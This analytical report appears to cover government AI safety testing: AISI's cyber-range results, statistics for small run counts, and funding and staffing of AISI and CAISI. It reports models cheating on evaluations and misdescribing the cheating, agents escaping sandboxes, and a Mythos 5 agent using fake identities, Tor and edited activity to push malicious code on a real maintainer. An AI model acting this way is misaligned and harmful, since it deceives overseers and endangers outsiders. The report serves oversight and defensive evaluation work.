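GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although The Decoder had reported that it did better than any other model on The Last Ones, an easier range.

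*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had used its 2.5-million-token limit, it would have stopped the median GPT-6.2 Astra run after about 3 percent of the tokens it needed, and might have concluded that the network was safe.

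AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. AISI could not have completed the 12 runs one after another in four days, so it must have run several at once.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The technical report lists other limits:

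- No security staff or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well on simulated machines.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

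The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. An attack that lasts 15 hours gives a security team time to notice it and cut off the attacker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, gave the model 52 percent for evasion, barely more than the 51 percent it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. If avoiding detection is still a weakness, AISI's range left out the obstacle most likely to stop the model. RAND also argues that hacking tests should include active defenders.

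The misconfiguration weakens AISI's claim to have built a network with no easy way in, but real companies misconfigure their routers too, and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. The lack of users and old equipment in the test network probably made the attack harder, since both tend to give intruders more opportunities. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve these results.

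Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's 11 successes. Both findings could be right, because a hardened target in one test may be much easier than a hardened target in another. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This is reasonable, since OpenAI's definition doesn't require anyone to be defending the target. The results don't show that either model could break into any well-run company, because the range has only one network. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns organisations to prepare but doesn't identify companies that could be breached.

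### What a few runs can show

The same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers need some way to allow for luck. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails 10 times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with 10 failures at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

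(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in 10 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. At that rate, an attacker who also tried 10 times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. By the same calculation, 10 successes in 10 runs show only that the true rate is above about 74 percent.

| Result | True success rate, at 95% confidence |
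|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Below about 26% |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April) | About 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (the newer Mythos Preview) | About 26% to 88% |
| 10 of 10 | Above about 74% |
| 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy) | Above about 76% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | Above about 78% |

The improvement from three completions to six could easily be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap of at least three completions would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version's lead over GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts, could just as easily be luck. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Ten runs each on one range can't settle that argument, though the average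 number of steps completed gives a little more information.

Stronger reassurance takes far more runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, testers would need 299 runs without a success. At $168 and 15.4 hours a run, that would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours. A government can afford this and can shorten the wait by running many attempts at once, but it would have to repeat the tests for every model and every range it cared about.

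All these figures depend on assumptions. NIST's guidance, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the scores arise, to analyse their results. The calculation above assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. These assumptions can fail in practice. RAND saw one AI model take advantage of progress a different model had already made against the same target. If testers didn't reset a range between runs, an early success could make later ones easier, and 12 runs would contain much less information than they appeared to.

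Repeating a test on the same network also can't show how a model would do on other networks. Suppose a model always beats half of all hardened company networks and never beats the other half. Ten runs on one network would give either 10 successes or none, although the model's success rate across all such networks is 50%. The router mistake in Zero Energy could have helped in every run, so more runs would not have revealed how much it mattered. A claim about hardened networks needs tests on several different networks, and the analysis has to separate differences between networks from luck between runs. When one range takes five months to build, adding networks takes far more work than adding tokens.

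### How tests wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Models have saturated AISI's ranges faster and faster.

| Range | First model to solve it | Which models had failed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Every earlier model that AISI had tried, including one released in February |
| Cooling Tower | A newer version of Mythos Preview, by June 2026 | The version that AISI tested for its April results |
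| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Cooling Tower remained unsolved for no more than about two months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed it. The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI's shorter tasks are also near the limit of what they can measure. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the tests useful for longer, but the results then depend partly on how efficiently a model uses its tokens.

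Tests can also become less informative when the flaws they use are public, because a model may have seen them in its training data or may find them online. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. The gap could mean that the model remembered many of the older answers, or that the newer flaws were harder to exploit. To separate the two explanations, testers would need old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

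Keeping test material secret avoids some of this problem. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models on exclusive data. But outsiders can't check tasks they haven't seen for mistakes, so they have to trust whoever wrote the tasks.

A saturated range still has some uses. AISI could compare how quickly and cheaply future models solve Zero Energy. The median cost fell by about 60 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which matters to anyone worried about attackers with less money. AISI could also use the range to find out when a model with openly published weights first reaches this level. But the range can't show whether a new model could beat a stronger network. AISI needs to build one to test that, preferably with defenders in it, and start early enough to finish before models can already beat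 it.

### When models cheat

A high score is misleading if the model got it by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal by going outside the task's scope or doing something its rules forbid. A model in a hacking test is meant to break into systems, but only those that belong to the task. The term "cheating" does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

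AISI checked five models on hacking tasks, and every one of them attempted to cheat at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

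With this many runs, luck could move each figure by about three percentage points either way, and perhaps by more if many of the runs repeated the same tasks. The difference between the top and bottom rows is probably real, but the figures for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too close to tell apart. More capable models did not cheat more or less often, and AISI takes this as a sign that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

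The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not part of the task, or probed the test software for the answer. In one case a model tried to reach AISI's own test systems from outside. AISI normally allows internet access in its hacking tests to see the most a model can do, but this also gives the model more ways to cheat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that models frequently take the easiest route to a goal, even when their instructions forbid it.

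Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes insisted that the rules allowed it. Testers also can't rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. It often didn't mention the cheating, and some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore used another AI system to inspect full records of the models' reasoning and actions. That system can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

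Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 50 honestly and passes another 10 by cheating. If nobody checks for cheating, it scores 60 percent. Counting the 10 as failures gives 50 percent, but the model might have solved some of them honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving them out gives 50 out of 90, or about 56 percent. None of these is obviously the right measure of the model's ability, so testers should state which method they used when they publish a score.

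The right method also depends on the threat. A model that finds the answer to a puzzle on the internet hasn't shown that it can break into a system whose weaknesses nobody has described. But breaking into a machine outside the task does show hacking ability, and a criminal wouldn't care that it broke the test's rules. A test of whether a model stays within its operator's instructions is meant to measure cheating.

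Zero Energy is a difficult case for AISI's definition, which covers unintended solutions that a task was not meant to permit. AISI had not intended the router mistake, but it had no particular solution in mind. AISI seems right to have counted the runs as successes and disclosed the mistake, because the range was supposed to measure the ability to find unplanned weaknesses.

AISI also has people read the records of the evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it has reported. This checking may take longer than a short access period allows. Cheating can completely ruin an evaluation, and AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI faces the problem too, and Hamin and Edelman discuss it in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on the centre's research blog.

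### Biology, chemistry and uplift studies

Software can check a flag in a second, but testers can't let someone make a nerve agent to find out whether a model's instructions work. Written questions about biology and chemistry are quick to mark and useful for spotting models that know very little. They are weaker evidence about a model that does well, because a correct answer doesn't show that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory, where they would also have to handle equipment and notice when something has gone wrong.

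An uplift study tests this more directly. Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill and randomly give some access to the model, while the others use ordinary sources such as textbooks and internet search. Everyone attempts the same task, usually a harmless one that requires skills similar to those needed for the dangerous task. The difference between the groups' success rates is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better at the work.

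Such studies need many people when the uplift is modest. If 10 percent of beginners succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it, a study needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the model raised success from 20 to 60 percent, 23 in each group would be enough. A small study can therefore detect a large effect but may easily miss a doubling of the success rate, which would be important if thousands of people were trying.

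The laboratory work takes most of the time, and extra computers would not make cells grow faster. If each of 400 people needed five days at a bench and the laboratory had 20 benches, the work would take 100 working days, or about 20 weeks. The researchers would also have to recruit and screen participants, get ethical and safety approval, pay supervisors and keep the comparison group from using AI, which is harder now that search engines show AI-generated answers.

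A newer frontier model can come out before a twenty-week laboratory study ends. A study that began when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally in July 2026 would have finished after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale in November. Such a study could still help if researchers also gave the model the participants' tasks as written tests and checked whether its scores predicted the laboratory results. If they did, testers could rely on the cheaper written tests for later models and repeat the laboratory study only occasionally.

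The results would still apply mainly to people like the participants. A model might do little for beginners, who can't carry out its advice, but help a trained chemist a great deal. The reverse could also be true. Using a harmless substitute for a dangerous task adds uncertainty, because the dangerous task may have a difficult step that the substitute lacks. Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on.

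Different choices on these points could lead two careful teams to different conclusions about the same model. NIST is trying to develop common practices for measuring uplift in its draft guide, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Agreement on methods would make studies easier to compare, but governments would still need laboratories, participants and several months for each one. Hacking studies can use the same design without a laboratory. AISI did not run such a study in its work on Zero Energy, so its results show what the Astra models did alone, not how much they would help a human attacker.

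## Keeping dangerous tests contained

A hacking test such as Zero Energy gives a model attack tools, many hours to work and no safeguards. If the model can also reach the internet, it can use those tools to attack people who have nothing to do with the test. In the last week of July 2026, AISI found that this had happened in one of its own evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar accidents.

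### Why testers connect agents to the internet

Real attackers download tools, look up newly published flaws and rent servers. A model tested without internet access may fail at a task it would have completed for a criminal, so testers would underestimate it. But a connection that lets the model download a hacking tool from a public website may also let it upload one.

Testers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what their commands can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that models become harder to test safely as they become more capable. The sandbox has to protect both the tester's own computers and everyone else's. To protect everyone else's, testers must also restrict the sandbox's network access.

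AISI had worked mostly on what agents could learn or break from inside a sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had worked out the institute's name and who one of its operators was from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures. Earlier in July, AISI's engineers had used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their research platform. The agents in the July incident didn't need to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

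### AISI's July incident

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking requests switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

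Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. That is about 21 percent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. These rates are therefore less reliable than they look, because one bad run may have led to several others. The other five models took no such actions, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run in 10 would have a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of not misbehaving in nine runs.

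In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

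On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The activity had started three days earlier, on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the test as it ran, so if the agent had not used Tor, it might have continued for longer.

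AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its intended limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents targeted outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats AISI's word for the attacks. "Unprompted" is accurate in that nobody asked the agents to attack outsiders, but AISI had asked them to attack something and had not told them that outsiders were off limits.

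AISI still can't say when, or whether, the agent treated its targets as real in its reasoning. The maintainer is in the same danger either way, but an agent that identifies the maintainer as a real person and deceives them anyway is much more worrying than one that mistakes GitHub for part of a simulation.

### How the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents compare

Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of 27 July. The company was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. The models reached the internet despite the isolation and identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source of information about the benchmark. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems in an attempt to cheat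 on the test.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) compares AISI's case to that of Anthropic, which disclosed within days that Claude had breached three companies during testing. CyberScoop reported that the testing company Irregular had its own incident on 29 July, during a capture-the-flag evaluation for OpenAI.

| Tester | How agents got beyond the test | Timing |
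|---|---|---|
| AISI | Through internet access that AISI had allowed | Began 25 July, noticed 28 July, public 4 August |
| OpenAI | By finding a route out of an isolated environment | Public 27 July |
| Irregular | By going beyond the boundaries of a capture-the-flag test | Happened 29 July, public 4 August |
| Anthropic | By reaching the open internet | Public by 31 July |

AISI took three days to notice the activity and another week to publish an account of it. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A week is fairly quick for an organisation that was still investigating, but the three-day delay in noticing the activity is the more serious failure.

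AISI could prevent a repeat largely by withdrawing a permission, but OpenAI had to fix barriers that had failed. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) records that both developers slowed reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, after these incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments for training and testing. When the company had its strongest models attack these environments, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Testers therefore can't assume that a sandbox will contain this year's models because it contained last year's.

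In AISI's evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing access tokens that another agent had left on GitHub. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for tests run by other organisations, including how it decides on requests for internet access and what should make a test stop. A public body may therefore need approval from the developer as well as its own managers before it runs a realistic test.

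### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most evaluation work after making three changes.

AISI tightened internet access first. Agents in this kind of test used to be connected to the internet by default, but staff must now justify the connection. AISI is also building finer network controls into its ranges. A list of approved websites might not have been enough in July, because GitHub hosts useful tools but is also where the agent tried to deceive people. A better filter would let an agent download a program but stop it from creating an account or posting a comment.

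AISI also added live monitoring of evaluations that can flag or block an action outside the task. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, had argued after the incident that detecting problems after they happen "will not be enough", as Muncaster reported. The NCSC then supported AISI's security work.

The remaining change was to test design. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limits in advance what the model could do in that case. Staff also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. This should make the tests safer and their results more accurate, since a model's score on an impossible task is a poor measure of its ability.

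AISI called this work a first phase, and it covers only "most" evaluation activity. In August, AISI had also promised to audit its past evaluations and to have METR carry out an independent review. The audit is important because AISI discovered the July activity through an agent's use of Tor, and similar episodes in earlier tests might have gone unnoticed.

Better containment won't remove the need for detection. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories locked down their tests quickly after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. AISI's July timeline supports her argument, since AISI stopped the agents an hour after the alert, but the alert took three days to arrive.

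### What CAISSI asks of testers

In October, CAISSI published advice on such incidents with the NSA and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. The advice applies especially to work on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). Much government testing is work of this kind.

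The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's stated or implied limits. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Counting near-misses gives testers a chance to fix a weakness before an agent exploits it, provided that staff report them.

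An action doesn't count as a control incident if the agent was following an attacker's instructions, such as ones hidden in a web page. AISI's case shows that this rule can be hard to apply. Mythos 5 left messages on GitHub that later agents used. If the agent that left them counts as an attacker, the later agents were following an attacker's instructions, and their actions might fall outside the definition. Testers would still want to record those actions, because communication between agents was part of the failure.

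AISI's July test, which took place before the agencies published their advice, met some of the practices and missed others:

| What the agencies recommend | What AISI did in July |
|---|---|
| Limit network access, with a list of permitted sites where possible | Gave agents open internet access |
| Tell agents clearly where the task ends | Did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone |
| Keep agents from communicating through unintended channels | Did not stop agents from leaving messages for one another on GitHub |
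| Monitor for unexpected activity | Relied on general security monitoring, which took three days to raise an alarm |
| Be able to stop agents quickly | Ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Contact affected parties and share information publicly | Told GitHub and others, then published a report |

The agencies also recommend drills, severity scores for incidents, and a way for outsiders to report attacks by an agent. Such reports could speed up detection, because a maintainer who receives odd messages from several new accounts may notice an attack before the tester does. But the maintainer would have to know that the attack came from a government test, and an agent using fake identities is unlikely to reveal that.

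Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the advice for leaving victims exposed. This is a fair complaint about any voluntary document, since such documents can't oblige a tester to warn victims or pay for repairs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting in May of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. It lists a related gap, the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users, among the subjects that need more work.

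### What containment costs

AISI announced the resumption 65 days after it discovered the incident, more than twice the 30 days of early access that the American executive order allows. If a developer had given AISI the same 30 days in August, the model could have been released before AISI resumed its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI could still test the model after release, but attackers would also have access to it.

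The work also took staff time. Several AISI teams contributed, and the engineers who can write a network filter or a monitor could often be building the harder ranges AISI needs instead.

Restrictions can also lower a model's score. An agent that can't download an obscure tool may fail for that reason alone. Testers can supply common tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones a capable model would choose. Real-time monitoring can also lower scores on long runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one permitted action in every 10,000, and a run contains 1,000 actions. The chance that it stops a run by mistake is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. If the model would otherwise succeed 60 percent of the time and testers count every stopped run as a failure, its score falls to about 54 percent. Leaving out the stopped runs would correct the score only if the monitor stopped successful and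 unsuccessful runs equally often, which it might not, since the most inventive attacks are also the most likely to look suspicious.

Demanding tests are still possible under tight controls. Six weeks after the resumption, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run. A low score would have been harder for AISI to interpret, because the controls might have lowered it. Testers can estimate this effect by comparing scores on harmless tasks run with and without the controls.

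Tests of behaviour are harder to contain without spoiling the result. Telling a model that everything it can reach is simulated does little harm in a test of hacking skill, but it may change what the model does in a test of whether it will deceive people. On 28 September AISI published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations put no real maintainer at risk, but they can't rule out that a model would behave differently with a real one.

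XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether better training explains the improvement or whether the newer models recognised the tests.

### Should governments run these tests at all?

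The July incident gives a government good reason to consider leaving such tests to others. The state, which should protect people from hacking, exposed the maintainer to it in an experiment the maintainer never agreed to join. The METR review matters because officials who investigate a failure in their own test are investigating themselves, as they would not be if a company had run it.

But cancelling the test would not have changed the model. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies often use models in-house without internal safeguards. An agent with the tendencies AISI saw in Mythos 5 could act on them inside such a company, with no government tester reading its records. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a similar defence from Irregular,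 that the incidents show "the need for rigorous testing". Irregular sells testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

An untested model may not carry the same risk to the public, because customers get a version with filters and AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. But filters can fail, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Anyone who stole a model's weights could also remove the safeguards altogether.

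The arguments against government testing are therefore weak, but there are strong reasons not to give agents open access to the internet. Most hacking tests can run on closed networks, with some loss of realism that testers can measure. Testing whether a model would deceive a real person is harder to contain, because a model that recognises a simulation may behave well only there. Testers could instead set up a real open-source project whose maintainers had agreed to take part, and block the agent from contacting anyone else. This would be slower and more expensive than a simulation, but nobody would become a test subject without knowing it.

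## Money, staff and independence

AISI's tighter controls need engineers who can build networks, write filters and watch agents as they work. CAISI, the American centre, has much less money to hire such people. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News, although most of the leading developers are American.

### What the testers can spend

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, described a smaller gap, with AISI receiving almost six times as much as CAISI. The ratios probably differ because of a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that CAISI had about $15 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026. Congress provided $10 million of this, and the rest came from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

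DSIT (2025), the British department that runs AISI, planned to spend £66 million on the institute in the year to March 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years. At the exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is almost six times $15 million, and £60 million is about eight times $10 million. The larger ratio is the better guide now that the two years of the loan have passed.

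DSIT meant the £60 million a year to "maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the final year's £60 million would buy about 6 percent less than the first year's. But in October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year, or about $134 million.

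American officials and legislators have also proposed increases. President Trump's budget request for the 2027 financial year includes $27 million for CAISSI. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make the centre permanent and authorise $20 million. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more, but a procedural rule kept the bill under a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law, so either bill could pass without CAISSI getting any more.

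How much money CAISI needs depends on what the government wants it to do. IFP estimates that $26 million a year would pay for basic tests of the main dangers, and $84 million for all the related work in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers. The centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

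IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. Testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country, so this is a poor target. But for the same reason, CAISI can't do AISI's job on an eighth of the money.

The administration could give CAISSI more money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that managers can move roughly 70 percent of it between projects. Raising CAISSI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. CAISSI's small budget is therefore at least partly the administration's choice, though increasing it this way would take money from other NIST laboratories.

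The EU AI Office is harder to compare because testing is only part of its work. The European Commission set it up in May 2024 with plans for more than 140 staff in five units, only one of which specialises in AI safety. The Office can also appoint outside experts, so it could do more testing than its own staff could alone. But its lawyers and engineers have work that AISI and CAISI don't, such as preparing fines that courts will uphold.

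### How many people $10 million pays for

If a technical employee costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, office space and administration, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. IFP assumes a cost of $350,000 per person, based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, plus about 80 percent for overheads. At that cost, the budget would cover 28 people.

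A testing centre also needs contractors and computing time. IFP adds 10 percent of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing. The table applies those percentages to the $300,000 assumption.

| Annual budget | Staff, if all the money pays for people | Staff, after contracts and computing | Money for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (current) | 33 | 28 | $0.7 million |
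| $20 million (House bill) | 66 | 56 | $1.4 million |
| $27 million (president's request) | 90 | 76 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (IFP's full estimate) | 280 | 237 | $5.7 million |

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISSI's staff. AISI has more than 100 technical employees, plus others in policy and operations, so CAISSI probably has a few dozen people. If it had 28, it would have fewer than five for each of the six tasks that Lutnick gave it in 2025, and some of them would be managers and support staff.

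One demanding project can occupy a whole team of that size. If five people spent five months building a range like Zero Energy, their time would cost $625,000. Running the test 12 times would cost about $2,000, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per attempt. For hacking tests on commercial models, a shortage of people is therefore a bigger problem than a shortage of computing.

Computing power matters more when a government has to run a large open-weight model on its own machines or do classified work on isolated ones. AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, so the figure overstates what it uses, but priority helps when it receives a model a few weeks before release.

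### Why hiring is hard

Testing hacking agents well requires knowledge of both machine learning and computer security, and AI developers also want to hire people who have both. Leading laboratories commonly advertise research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, plus shares. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell stock to the public, so the shares may be worth more than the salary. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum, which NIST can do through special pay categories for scientists and senior experts.

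Federal hiring is also slow. Agencies commonly take about three months to fill a vacancy, and a security clearance can take several months more. By then, the developer may have released a successor to the model the recruit was supposed to test. Until the clearance arrives, the recruit can't use classified computers or read the intelligence that makes a weapons test realistic.

Britain's AISI sponsors visas for technical jobs, so it can recruit from abroad, but people who need a security clearance should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A researcher who has just moved to the UK might therefore have to wait years to join the most sensitive work.

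Many of the best candidates come from the developers. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who have worked at a developer know which tests it is likely to skimp on when a launch is close. But a tester who still owns shares in a former employer, or hopes to work there again, has a reason to be lenient, and one who left after a quarrel may be too harsh.

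The usual remedies for conflicts of interest make it harder for a small centre to staff its tests. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A recruit from a laboratory must therefore either sell any shares in it, which can be difficult while the company is private, or stay out of its evaluations. If two of CAISI's four hacking experts had to stay out of every OpenAI test, half the team would be missing for some of the most important models. A compulsory wait before testers can join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also put off people who want only a few years in government.

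### What has helped recruitment

AISI has hired well without matching the laboratories' pay, though it gives technical staff an allowance on top of their basic salary. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000 (about $114,000 to $181,000). Even the top of that range is below the salary that IFP assumes for CAISSI, so pay alone can't explain AISI's success in hiring.

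AISI staff can test frontier models before their public release and work alongside well-known researchers. They also have good reason to think officials will listen. Transformer notes that Leung also advised the prime minister on AI, and that Adam Beaumont, appointed interim director in September 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list weaknesses that AISI found, but neither lists any from CAISSI, according to Transformer. CAISSI may have reported some privately, but a researcher choosing between the two can see only AISI's findings. AISI can also offer some job security, since its budget plan runs to 2030.

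OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the Commerce Department programme that subsidises semiconductor factories. OpenAI argues that this would let CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively. The chip programme is a useful precedent because it is also part of NIST and needed financiers and semiconductor engineers, who are as rare in government as AI researchers. But it had billions of dollars to distribute and could afford a large staff. Permission to pay $400,000 a year would help CAISI much less, since 25 such salaries would use up its entire $10 million budget before overheads.

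OpenAI also proposes temporary "tours of duty" for researchers. These would bring in people who know the latest training methods. More testers would also expect to return to a developer, so the rules on shares and job negotiations would matter more.

### CAISSI's leadership in 2026

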